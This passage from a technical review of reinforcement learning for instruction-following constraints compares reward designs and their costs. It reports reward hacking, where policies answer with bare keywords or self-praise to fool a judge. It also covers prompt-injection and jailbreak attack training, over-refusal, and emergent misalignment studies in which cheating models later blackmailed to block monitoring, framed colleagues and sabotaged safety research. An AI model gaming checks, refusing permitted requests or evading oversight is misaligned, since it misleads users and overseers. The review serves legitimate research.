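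This may also explain why the size of the bonus matters less than one might expect. Every value of α tested, from 0.001 to 1, preserved quality, though larger values led to smaller gains in constraint satisfaction. When every response in a group passes, a bonus of 0.001 produces practically the same advantages as a bonus of 0.1.

The next table shows what each bound contributes, using Qwen3 1.7B without thinking.

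| Reward | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Response quality | Log-probability | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checkers only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

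Without the lower bound, very short responses get the bonus too, and the result is nearly the same as with checkers alone. Without the upper bound, responses become longer and more predictable, and quality falls by about half a point. The full version raises satisfaction by 6.56 points, with a negligible 0.03-point gain in quality.

Each bound depends on a single sampled response, so it could easily be too high or too low. To test whether this matters, the researchers sampled eight responses of each kind, calculated confidence intervals for the two averages, and trained with a narrower and a wider range. Satisfaction was 28.67 percent and quality 4.04 with the narrower range, compared with 30.67 percent and 4.00 with the wider one, so the method doesn't depend on the exact values of the bounds.

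The upper bound can still reject good answers. Suppose a constraint is so loose that it doesn't affect the response, like the 487-word limit for a question about an ice rink. The two reference responses and a new response from the untrained policy are then three draws from the same distribution. The new one will exceed ℓ₁ about half the time and earn no reward, although it is as good as the others. This may be one reason satisfaction rises more slowly with CALIF.

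### CALIF compared with checkers and judges

Averaged across the five settings that Yoon and colleagues tested, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64 percent, while quality went from 4.51 to 4.59. Using the checkers alone had raised satisfaction to 44.93 percent, but with a quality of 2.96. CALIF thus keeps about 43 percent of the gain in satisfaction from using checkers alone. The rest of that gain is worth less than it seems, because it includes responses like "config" that pass the checks but that no user would want.

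The comparison by prompt supports this. On prompts where the response failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by only 0.28 points, compared with 2.05 under checker-only training. On prompts where the response passed both times, quality didn't change. For the three requests in the previous section, the CALIF policy explained the Python function, defined each of the four musical terms, and gave several sentences on relativistic speed. The judge scored these responses 7, 6 and 7, compared with 1, 1 and 2 after checker-only training.

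GPT-5.6 Sol also compared the two policies' responses side by side, with each pair shown in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position. CALIF won 1,065 of 1,500 comparisons, tied 213 and lost 222. This shows that CALIF's responses are better than the checker-only policy's, but that is a low standard because many of the checker-only responses were so bad.

On the nine measures from AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, the CALIF policies beat their starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the checker-only policies did so in 14. Three of the five exceptions were on ComplexBench's utility measure, which covers the usefulness and factual accuracy of the answer. The scores of all five CALIF policies changed by less than one point on this measure. CALIF seems to preserve the usefulness of answers without improving it, and most of its gains come from better compliance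 with other requirements.

Yoon and colleagues also tried replacing likelihood with a judge's score. A passing response got the bonus of 0.1 if its score was above the judge's average on the training prompts. The judge was either the original model or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Source of the bonus | Tülu 3 8B, satisfaction (%) | Tülu 3 8B, quality | Qwen3 4B thinking, satisfaction (%) | Qwen3 4B thinking, quality |
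|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 29.78 | 5.23 | 43.33 | 4.95 |
| Original model as judge | 28.11 | 4.64 | 39.33 | 5.23 |
| Larger model as judge | 26.89 | 5.43 | 41.00 | 5.32 |

CALIF led on satisfaction in both settings, but a judge produced higher quality in three of the four comparisons. The judges had an advantage on quality because they used the same grading prompt in training that GPT-5.6 Sol used in the test. Across all 11 measures, including these two, CALIF beat both judges on 10 for Tülu 3 and on 7 for Qwen3 4B. A developer who mainly wants better answers and can afford a judge may still prefer one. The experiment doesn't test the original threshold of Pyatkin and colleagues, which adds a full point for a good score and subtracts half a point for a poor one.

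CALIF's main attraction is that it requires little extra computation. The frozen original model is already in memory for the KL penalty, and computing the probability of a finished text takes one pass through it, far less computation than having a judge write an evaluation. The model also has to write two reference responses per prompt, about 190,000 for the training set, but only once. CALIF still preserved most of the original quality when the researchers removed the KL penalty. Without that penalty, and apart from preparing the reference responses, CALIF needs no more passes through the original model than an ordinary training run.

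The method assumes that the original model already answers requests well. For a base model without SFT, neither bound would be a good measure of quality. Even if the original model is good, answers better than its own earn no extra reward for their quality.

### A stronger KL penalty

If drifting from the original model causes the damage, a developer could simply make drifting more expensive. In theory, this should work very well. The ideal policy from the previous section, which keeps the original model's preferences among passing responses, would also meet the constraints. It gives each response a probability proportional to

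π_ref(y | x) · e^(v/β),

where x is here the full prompt with its constraint. With β = 0.05, a pass multiplies a response's weight by e²⁰, or about 485 million. Even if the original model passes only 22 percent of the time, the ideal policy would pass almost always.

Actual training fell far short of this ideal. Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B with checkers alone and seven values of β between 0 and 0.05. Larger values reduced the loss of quality, and at 0.05 the quality score was 3.98, the same as the untrained model's. But constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00 percent, compared with 28.78 for CALIF at about the same quality. A training run has a limited number of steps, and the penalty applies to every change in the policy, including those needed to meet more constraints. The test also includes constraints that were not used in training, and the formula for the ideal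 policy doesn't apply to them.

Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their trap prompts. The hacking rate stayed high without the intent check, even when they added a KL penalty. When they used the check, adding a KL penalty of 0.005 lowered Qwen2.5 7B's IFEval score from 83.73 to 82.62 and its general average from 67.18 to 65.88.

A moderate penalty can still be useful alongside another remedy. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* raised β from 0.001 to 0.01 and added a length penalty when training a model for general chat with a reward model. With the smaller β, the reward kept rising while benchmark scores stagnated. But the reward measured overall quality, so this result doesn't show that the same setting would protect quality under a checker reward.

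### What each remedy gains and costs

The table's second column gives the change from the starting model with checkers alone, and the third gives the change with the remedy.

| Remedy | Gain in constraint satisfaction (points) | Change in quality | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model threshold | IFBench: 19.1, then 4.5 | AlpacaEval 2: −12.2, then −1.9 | An 8-billion-parameter reward model |
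| Intent check | IFEval: 11.1 with the check (Qwen2.5 7B) | Hacking rate reduced from 14.53 to 7.60 percent | A 32-billion-parameter judge on eight GPUs |
| CALIF, five settings | IFBench: 18.0, then 7.7 | Rating out of 10: −1.55, then +0.08 | Two responses per prompt in advance, and at most one extra pass per response |
| KL penalty of 0.05 | IFBench: 19.2, then 0.8 | Rating out of 10: −1.82, then 0.00 | None |

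The results in these rows come from different models and different measures of quality, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. A fair comparison would train the same model separately with each remedy and count the responses that both pass the checks and answer the request well.

The KL penalty restored quality without extra computation but lost nearly all of the gain in constraint satisfaction. CALIF kept more of that gain at about the same quality, and it needs no second model. But the only tests of CALIF come from the paper that introduced it, and they used models with at most 8 billion parameters. The reward-model threshold had a weaker result in its original experiment, but a second team has adopted a version of it for a 32-billion-parameter model that now handles 116 million requests a month.

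## Adding judged requirements to the reward

The other repair splits the prompt into separate requirements, because a single score for the whole response doesn't show which ones the policy neglected. Code checks the requirements it can, and a language model judges the rest.

Suppose the manager writes: "Tell the staff why there is no summer party. Use at most 50 words, mention 'budget' twice, keep the tone friendly and promise a winter party." Code can check the length and the keyword, but a judge has to assess the tone and the promise. Response A meets all four requirements. Response B is "Budget, budget." Response C is a friendly explanation that includes the promise, but it has 55 words. The table gives their rewards under three formulas that teams have used. For the average, the code and the judge each return 1 only if the response meets both of its requirements.

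| Response | Code | Judge | Average of the two | Fraction of requirements met | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

All three formulas rank A above B, which checkers alone don't do. But "Budget, budget! See you at the winter party, friends!" would get the full reward under each formula without explaining anything, because none of the four requirements covers the request itself. Adding judged requirements works only if the list includes the request or enough requirements on content.

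### VerIF

Peng and colleagues published the first formula in June 2025 as VerIF. QwQ-32B gives a single verdict on all of a prompt's judged requirements together, and the program averages it with the code's verdict. The judged requirements in the training set, VerInstruct, describe the style and content of an existing answer, so they also cover part of the request.

Before training, the team checked whether sampling produced passing responses that reinforcement learning could reinforce. They sampled up to 64 responses to each IFEval prompt. The share of prompts with at least one passing response was over 20 percentage points higher than the share passed with a single attempt. They then used GRPO to train the Tülu 3 SFT model and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

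| Benchmark | Tülu 3 SFT before | Tülu 3 SFT after | R1-Distill 7B before | R1-Distill 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (strict) | 68.4 | 84.5 | 59.9 | 75.6 |
| Multi-IF, third turn | 40.3 | 54.0 | 32.7 | 41.9 |
| SysBench | 33.2 | 54.7 | 16.9 | 26.5 |
| FollowBench | 62.0 | 68.6 | 53.9 | 61.0 |
| CFBench | 63.0 | 72.0 | 66.0 | 68.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 7.9 | 22.0 | 16.6 | 15.5 |

VerInstruct contains only single-turn English prompts, but the gains carried over to Multi-IF's multilingual conversations and to SysBench, which tests whether a model obeys a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. The IFEval scores are probably a little too high, because the team used IFEval to choose which saved version of each model to report.

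The rise on AlpacaEval 2 contrasts with the sharp drop Pyatkin and colleagues saw after checker-only training, but their model had already been through DPO, while the Tülu 3 SFT model started at 7.9 and had much more room to improve. The reasoning model's score fell by about a point. Peng and colleagues don't report an AlpacaEval score for training with code alone, so the judge's contribution to the rise is unknown. The released Tülu 3 model, which had both DPO and reinforcement learning, scored 39.9 in the same evaluation. It scored slightly higher than the VerIF model on FollowBench (70.3) but lower on IFEval (79.7).

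### What code and judge each contribute

The team repeated the training of the Tülu 3 SFT model with parts of the reward removed.

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code and judge | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Judge for all requirements | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Judge for judged requirements only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
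| Code for checkable constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Code and a weaker judge (Qwen2.5-72B) | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

Training with a reward from code alone gave the worst results on all three tests. Most of VerInstruct's constraints are judged requirements, which that reward doesn't cover. On CFBench, which has many judged requirements, the policy scored four points lower after training than its starting model. But when Zeng and colleagues trained on the checkable part of the same data set, CFBench scores rose. The prompts may explain the difference. If the prompts in the code-only run still included the judged requirements, the policy could get the full reward while ignoring them.

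Rewarding only the judged requirements gave a higher IFEval score than rewarding only the checkable ones, which is odd because IFEval contains only checkable constraints. The gap is 1.5 points, or about eight prompts, so it may be chance. Rewarding the judged requirements may also have trained the policy on some of the formats that IFEval tests. The paper's main text assigns format constraints to code, but its appendix counts them among the judged requirements because code can't easily verify some of them.

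When the judge assessed every requirement, scores were two to three points lower on each test than with the full method. A larger drop would not have been surprising, because language models had judged length and keywords poorly in the pilot test. The choice of judge mattered more. Replacing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B lowered the IFEval score by 7.6 points, even though code still checked length and keywords. Peng and colleagues suspect that assessing several requirements in one pass takes step-by-step reasoning, which Qwen2.5-72B was not trained to do. Because the judge's verdict makes up half of the reward, an unreliable verdict could also obscure the signal from the code.

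### Requirements for sections of a document

Goldstein and colleagues designed LIFT-Train, released in October 2026, to put the content of the answer into the reward. Each of its 34,258 tasks asks for a document on a topic taken from Wikipedia, usually with an outline. One task is a document on the Ice Hockey World Championships. Its history section must discuss the championships' significance and their origins, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and be in German. The program extracts each section and tests its constraints on that text alone. The reward is

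R = 0.1 · (share of outline constraints met) + 0.9 · (share of all other constraints met).

The second group, which the paper describes as content, also includes the checkable constraints on language, keywords, letter case and emojis. In eight of LIFT-Train's ten subsets, a section can have as many checkable constraints as judged ones. A response that reproduced the outline, met every checkable constraint and failed every judged one would therefore earn roughly 0.55, although the paper argues that a response without a meaningful document would earn close to nothing. The policy still has a reason to write real content, since that is the only way to earn the rest of the reward.

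The next table gives the results for Qwen2.5 7B after 180 steps, with the scores multiplied by 100.

| Benchmark | Before | After LIFT-Train | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 82.2 | +39.9 |
| IFEval | 71.2 | 72.3 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 27.8 | +0.8 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 40.1 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 32.7 | +0.3 |

The large gain is on LIFT-Bench, which uses the same task generator, reward and judge as training. The other four gains are so small that they may be due to chance. The policy learned to write documents to a specification, but there is little sign that it learned to follow other kinds of instruction.

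The model that collapsed when trained on IFTrain did not collapse when trained on LIFT-Train. Its median response stayed between 389 and 533.5 words through step 390, and no sampled response under 30 words earned a reward of 0.8 or more. The task is part of the reason, because a document with several sections can't be 18 words long.

The researchers therefore trained another policy on only the tasks without an outline. These tasks state their constraints in running text that applies to the whole answer, much like IFTrain's prompts, but the reward still includes content. This policy's responses didn't collapse either. But the topics still differ, since IFTrain's requests come from real chats, many of which need only a short answer, while every LIFT task asks for a document. Training on the same outline-free prompts twice, once with the judged requirements in the reward and once without, would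 isolate the effect of the reward.

A separate experiment with Qwen3-32B tested how far the skill carries over between tasks with outlines and tasks without them. Training only on tasks with outlines raised the score on tasks without them from 0.604 to 0.805, while training on both kinds raised it to 0.896. Training only on tasks without outlines raised the score on tasks with them from 0.691 to 0.798, while training on both kinds raised it to 0.919. Presenting easy tasks before hard ones made no difference.

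### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, and a judge decides whether a response meets each one. Rubric rewards usually leave every criterion to the judge, including those that code could test. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name and a training method, RIFL. Experts wrote the training prompts, and a version of Llama 4 Maverick fine-tuned on thousands of expert rubrics wrote the criteria. A second fine-tuned copy served as the judge, and a response earned the reward only if it met every criterion.

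RIFL raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on AdvancedIF from 51.4 to 58.1, and its score on MultiChallenge, a benchmark of difficult multi-turn conversations, from 37.4 to 40.3. Its IFEval score barely changed, but it was already 89.9 before training.

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, had experts write the rubrics as well. Their training set has about 900 prompts, mostly business writing and scheduling, with 10 to 40 criteria each and a median of 19. The reward is the fraction of criteria met, as judged by GPT-5-mini. A Qwen3 4B model with thinking met 57.9 percent of the criteria on held-out prompts before training and 73.4 percent afterwards. Its score rose from 28.2 to 36.6 on AdvancedIF and from 41.1 to 51.2 on MultiChallenge. Although every training prompt had a single turn, the largest gain on MultiChallenge was in remembering instructions from earlier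 turns, from 23.6 to 45.7 percent. Mehta and colleagues suggest that tracking many criteria in one prompt is the same skill as tracking instructions spread over a conversation. They ran the training only once and did not test this explanation.

The paper presents AdvancedIF as an independent test with different rubric authors. But the paper's own authors work at Surge AI, which supplied AdvancedIF's prompts and rubrics, so AdvancedIF and the paper's own set may share phrasing and instructions to writers. MultiChallenge comes from a different team, so the ten-point gain there is better evidence for transfer.

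The two projects also disagree on how to combine the criteria. Mehta and colleagues argue for rewarding the fraction of criteria met, because a response that meets 28 of 30 should earn more than one that meets 15. He and colleagues got 58.1 on AdvancedIF with an all-or-nothing reward and 53.6 with the fraction. They suggest the all-or-nothing reward did better because the benchmark also requires a response to meet every criterion, and because the fraction may let in more noise from a judge that makes mistakes on single criteria. The reported score for a mixture of the two rewards is 55.7, but its three category scores average 52.8, so the table has at least one error and the size of the difference is uncertain.

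### Instruction following in a full recipe

*Rufus-Air*, Amazon's 2026 recipe for training a model with 106 billion parameters (12 billion active per token), has eight stages. The fourth stage, instruction following, comes after reinforcement learning on reasoning and on programming, and it mixes two data sets. The first has 14,000 single-turn prompts, and Python functions check every constraint. The second has 13,000 conversations, averaging 6.1 turns and 2.7 criteria. Python checks the criteria it can, and a language model judges the rest, such as whether an answer avoids shellfish after the user mentioned an allergy in the first turn. Both data sets use an all-or-nothing reward.

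A language model played the user in these conversations and tried to make the assistant fail by adding instructions, revising earlier ones and introducing distractions. Some conversations had a system prompt that the user challenged. The developers dropped prompts that the policy passed more than 80 percent of the time and those that a stronger model failed in all four attempts.

| Benchmark | Before the stage | After the stage |
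|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| MultiChallenge | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| AdvancedIF | 45.5 | 62.9 |
| GPQA | 67.9 | 71.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 87.6 | 86.4 |

Code therefore supplied the whole reward for about half of the prompts and an unreported share for the rest. The recipe has no run without the judge, so we can only guess how much each part contributed to the gains. The Python checks probably contributed most to the gain on IFBench, and the conversations to the gain on MultiChallenge, because each data set resembles the corresponding test.

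How closely the training data resemble the benchmark may also explain why AdvancedIF scores rose unevenly. LIFT-Train, which uses documents, added 0.9 points. RIFL and ComplexConstraints, whose training prompts came from the company that wrote the benchmark, added 6.7 and 8.4. Rufus-Air's stage added 17.4 with data that cover the benchmark's three areas: many constraints, several turns and system prompts. The starting models also differ, so this explanation is only plausible. A checker reward also raised the score a little in two of the five settings that Yoon and colleagues tested.

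During the stage, the average response shrank from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600, apparently including thinking, and the final answers also became shorter. *Rufus-Air* treats this as a sign of precision, because padding can break a constraint. But shorter answers were also a symptom of reward hacking in the checker-only runs, and the recipe doesn't report chat quality immediately before and after the stage. The first such scores come three stages later, when the model won 83.1 percent of comparisons on the difficult prompts of Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, but only 38.6 percent on its creative writing prompts. The vendor's own version of the model scored 55.0 and 60.3 percent, respectively. The weakness in creative writing could have arisen at any earlier stage.

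### The cost of judging

In the VerIF training of the Tülu 3 SFT model, each step produced 512 responses. Judging them with QwQ-32B took about 180 seconds on eight GPUs, or roughly 80 percent of the step's time. That left about 45 seconds for everything else, including generating the responses and updating the model. The judge assessed all of a response's judged requirements in one call, so each step needed 512 calls. Separate questions would have required about 2,500, because prompts averaged nearly five such requirements.

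Peng and colleagues then trained a smaller judge, IF-Verifier-7B. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 130,000 of QwQ-32B's step-by-step verdicts on responses from six models. IF-Verifier-7B uses one GPU and takes 120 seconds per training step, a twelfth of the GPU time QwQ-32B needs.

| Judge in training | IFEval | SysBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 54.7 | 68.6 |
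| IF-Verifier-7B | 80.0 | 49.5 | 68.8 |
| The same 7B model without fine-tuning | 77.1 | 42.7 | 62.0 |

The small judge matches the large one on FollowBench but trails it by about five points on the other two tests. A developer with little hardware might accept the lower scores.

Expert rubrics shift much of the work to people. For ComplexConstraints, one expert wrote a prompt and a reference response, then the rubric was written, and a second expert reviewed the work. Generated rubrics take less human work, but they omit some criteria that experts would include and add others that experts wouldn't. When He and colleagues compared their generator's criteria with those of experts, the F1 score was 0.79. F1 combines the share of generated criteria that experts also listed with the share of expert criteria that the generator produced, and a perfect match scores 1.

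### Judges' errors

Goldstein and colleagues' comparison of judges with human annotators also shows which kinds of error each judge makes. The table covers four judges that read only the relevant passage. The F1 score here averages how well a judge identifies met requirements and how well it identifies failed ones.

| Judge | Failed requirements accepted (of 78) | Met requirements rejected (of 227) | F1 |
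|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30 | 72 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 39 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29 | 96 | 0.56 |

The researchers chose Gemma for its F1 score. It accepted 58 percent of the responses that failed a requirement, so most of its errors were false passes, whereas the audited code checkers erred mainly by rejecting good responses. False passes are the more dangerous error in training, and a developer who worries more about them might prefer Qwen3-32B, even though it has a lower F1 score and rejects about a third of the responses that meet a requirement.

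These errors add up when a rubric is long and the reward is all-or-nothing. Suppose a prompt has eight criteria and a judge errs on each independently, at Gemma's rates. A flawless response would earn the reward about 81 percent of the time, and a response that breaks one criterion about 48 percent of the time. GRPO would still favor the better response on average, but would need many more samples than with a reliable checker. The rates in actual training may differ, because the comparison did not use a random sample of responses.

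Training a judge on human verdicts helps. He and colleagues collected expert judgments of individual criteria, fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick on about 5,000 prompts and then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, rewarding agreement with the experts. Fine-tuning raised the F1 score from 0.515 to 0.656, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.728, about the same as that of OpenAI's o3-mini. They also report that the fine-tuned judge was harder to fool, but their evidence for this consists of examples.

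### Responses written for the judge

In the RIFL experiments, the policy learned to add self-praise such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the judge accepted it as evidence. Code that counts words can't be fooled this way. In response, He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric. One requires the response to be free of odd additions such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires its last sentence to be complete. When they removed these criteria, self-praise and overlong responses returned. They report that the criteria solved the problem in their experiments, but both target tricks the team had already seen.

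Judged rewards can also make responses longer, the opposite of what happened with checkers alone. In an earlier version of *Rufus-Air*'s instruction-following stage, the rubrics had about ten criteria each, some of them for optional content. The policy began to write long, repetitive answers that touched on as many criteria as possible. The developers then kept only the required criteria. The rubrics caused the problem, since even a perfect judge would have rewarded the extra content. A judge that favors long responses for their own sake would make it worse.

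A rising reward does little to help detect such behavior. In the VerIF ablation, the reward grew faster with the judge alone than with code and judge together, but the model trained that way followed instructions less well on most tests. Peng and colleagues suspect that a judge is easier to fit or hack than code. The judged requirements may also have been easier to meet.

*Rufus-Air* reports no serious hacking in its instruction-following stage. It attributes this to the policy already following instructions fairly well by then, which leaves little room to exploit the judge. Training with a learned reward model for open-ended quality comes last because, according to the paper, that model is easier to exploit. This reasoning comes from experience and was not tested in an experiment.

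Mehta and colleagues try to remove weaknesses in the criteria before training starts. The person who writes each criterion grades a reference response by hand and checks that the judge agrees. The writer then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as a violation until the writer specified repeated stressed consonants at the start of words. The team compared responses from before and after training and found no systematic loss of quality, but gave no figures. As with code checkers, developers would need to test the criteria again on samples from late in training.

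## Testing whether the training changes conduct beyond the constraints

A policy trained on word limits and keywords might also learn to respect stated limits of any kind, including safety rules, or it might learn to pass tests without doing what the user wants. Both habits earn the reward, so the checker can't distinguish them.

### Putting the constraint before the request

When asked for the tiramisu recipe without repeated words, many models write a normal recipe and break the rule. Pyatkin and colleagues report that after IF-RLVR, models tend to follow the rule at the expense of the recipe. Another of their examples asks for a one-sentence summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet, which is unlikely to produce the best summary. Yoon and colleagues measured a drop in response quality, which is consistent with models putting the constraint ahead of the request.

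Users differ in how much they care about meeting a constraint relative to the rest of the response. A user who has to paste an announcement into a form with a 100-word maximum needs the limit met before anything else. A manager who wants "budget" mentioned twice would probably prefer a clear explanation that mentions it once to a response that mentions it twice but explains nothing. A reward made only of checkers treats both cases alike because it measures only whether the constraint was met.

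The reward also gives the policy no incentive to point out the conflict. A question to the manager about which requirement matters more is rewarded only if it happens to pass the checks, and even then it gets no more reward than the reply "Budget, budget."

### Obeying the higher-ranking instruction

Pyatkin and colleagues connect this problem to the instruction hierarchy, a rule for choosing between conflicting instructions. OpenAI's version ranks instructions by their source: the system message comes first, then the developer, the user and finally the output of tools such as web search. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule as a procedure. B₀ is the set of all possible responses, and Cᵢ is the set that satisfies the instructions from source i, counting from the top. Then

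Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

If the system message allows at most 50 words and the user asks for 200, no response satisfies both, so the model ignores the length the user requested. The procedure doesn't settle the tiramisu case, because the recipe and the ban on repeated words come from the same user. A prompt elsewhere in the paper includes a rule that the later of two equally ranked instructions wins. That rule would favor the constraint only because it usually comes last.

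The OpenAI team trained GPT-5 Mini to follow the hierarchy using constraints much like IFEval's. Each task has a high-ranking instruction, such as to include the word "kiwi", to write only JSON or never to reveal a PIN, and Python code that checks whether the response follows it. An attacking language model writes the lower-ranking message. It tests messages on the current policy and revises them based on which ones cause a violation, so the attacks become harder as the policy improves. The instructions stay easy to follow so that a failure reflects the wrong choice between instructions rather than, say, poor counting.

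A policy could pass all the PIN tasks by refusing every request. The researchers therefore added tasks with harmless requests that the attacker rewrites to look forbidden, which the policy fails if it refuses. In one, the system message contains a secret PIN and the user asks for a dummy PIN for testing. The table shows the effect of leaving these tasks out. Scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

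| Training tasks | Obeying the higher-ranking instruction | Avoiding needless refusals | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 77.3 |
| Without the harmless requests | 95.7 | 83.1 | 97.4 | 61.3 |

The model that refused too much scored higher on both obedience and safety, so a developer who looked only at those two measures would have chosen it. Similarly, a developer who looks only at constraint satisfaction would choose a policy that answers "config".

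The effects of training on the full set carried over to tests that code can't grade. In the next table, prompt injection means hiding instructions in a web page or other tool output.

| Test | GPT-5 Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which human attackers failed (%) | 63.8 | 88.2 |
| Unsafe behavior, with a safety policy in the system message (%) | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| Resistance to prompt injection, internal test (%) | 44 | 100 |
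| Resistance to prompt injection, CyberSecEval 2 (%) | 88 | 91 |
| Science questions (GPQA) (%) | 83 | 83 |
| Chat comparisons won against o1 (%) | 71 | 66 |
| User preference score (out of 100) | 46 | 40 |

The human attackers were 127 remote workers who shared a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type they broke. But the protection has limits, because an attacking model gradually succeeded more often as the team trained it against the finished policy.

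The accompanying blog post, OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), lists the last three rows under "No capability regressions", although two of the scores fell and the paper acknowledges slight regressions. The reward may have contributed, because the code checks whether the answer follows the high-ranking instruction, not whether the answer is good. The team mixed in a small set of tasks such as writing and tool use to prevent such losses, but these may not have been enough.

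The safety result also depends on a written policy. The training made the model better at obeying the rules in its system message, which helps developers who write good rules, but this result doesn't show that the model acquired better values of its own.

### Training with and without conflicts

IH-Challenge trains on conflicts between instructions, which ordinary constraint training lacks. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) tested how much these conflicts matter. They used 7,192 of Tülu 3's constraint prompts, with the constraint in the system message and the request in the user's message. A language model rewrote half of the requests to conflict with the constraint. In one example, the system message requires at least eight highlighted sections and the user asks for no special formatting. The original checker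 still determines the reward, so a response is rewarded for following the system message.

The researchers also trained models on the same number of prompts without conflicts. They then put safety rules in the system message and tested the models on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | Before training (%) | Trained without conflicts (%) | Trained with conflicts (%) |
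|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 73.25 | 61.50 | 54.65 |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.05 | 57.95 | 41.25 |
| Qwen3 14B | 49.60 | 41.05 | 31.80 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 88.05 | 94.50 | 71.10 |

Zheng and colleagues use these results to argue that training needs to include conflicts. They don't compare the models trained without conflicts with the untrained ones, but their figures show that harmful compliance fell by 6 to 12 points after this training in the three Qwen models and rose by more than 6 points in Phi. Needless refusals can't explain the decreases, because the Qwen models trained without conflicts still answered at least 98 percent of harmless prompts.

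This is the closest published test of whether ordinary constraint training affects safety, and the training improved safety in the Qwen models. But it placed every constraint in the system message and told the model to give that message priority. The Qwen models may just have learned to pay more attention to the system message, which is where the safety rules appeared in the test. Most IF-RLVR data puts the constraint in the user's prompt, so training on it might not have the same effect.

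Phi started out much worse at following instructions. Training without conflicts raised its score from 47 to 63 percent on prompts where the system message and the user agree, so Phi may have become better at following all kinds of instructions, including harmful ones. The paper reports no error ranges, so the increase could also be due to chance.

Zheng and colleagues got a much worse result with the same checkers when they trained with conflicts but with reasoning turned off. Qwen3 14B complied with only 0.15 percent of the harmful prompts, but it also answered only 12.8 percent of the harmless ones. Phi's IFBench score rose, but the model had learned to write meaningless fragments that fit the required format. Whether simple checks teach a useful habit therefore depends heavily on the rest of the training.

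### From gaming a test to misconduct elsewhere

Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025), subtitled "hacking harmless tasks generalizes to misaligned behavior", is the study closest to keyword counts and length limits because its tasks are harmless. But its models imitated examples chosen because they showed reward hacking, whereas a policy in IF-RLVR finds its own ways to pass a checker, many of which involve no gaming. The study therefore doesn't show that rewarding a model for passing checkers has the same effect.

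Reinforcement learning can cause emergent misalignment too, at least in programming. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. The models then sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B, using 103 coding problems whose tests they had changed so that correct programs would fail. The system prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests run.

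After 24 training steps, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly 100 percent of the time. The researchers then placed them in simulated situations unrelated to coding. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system, and in another it could frame a colleague for violating financial rules. Average misconduct across all the tests rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to.

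Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the Anthropic experiment with open models and found that the wider misconduct appeared inconsistently. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the effect outside programming too, in reasoning models rewarded for incorrect answers.

Jose and Stastny also found that a few words in the training prompt could prevent cheating from spreading to other misconduct. When the prompt said that the only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking was acceptable in this case, the models still cheated, but their misconduct scores elsewhere stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. The spread therefore seems to depend on how the prompt presents the behavior as well as on the behavior itself.

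This result makes it hard to predict what constraint training does. When a prompt requires exactly two mentions of "budget", the checker tests what the prompt states, so a bare "Budget, budget." may count as obedience rather than cheating. A good answer can also usually pass, whereas the altered coding tests rejected correct programs. Both differences suggest that constraint training is less risky. However, no training prompt gives the policy permission to ignore the request, and a policy that collapses into one-word answers ignores it thousands of times.

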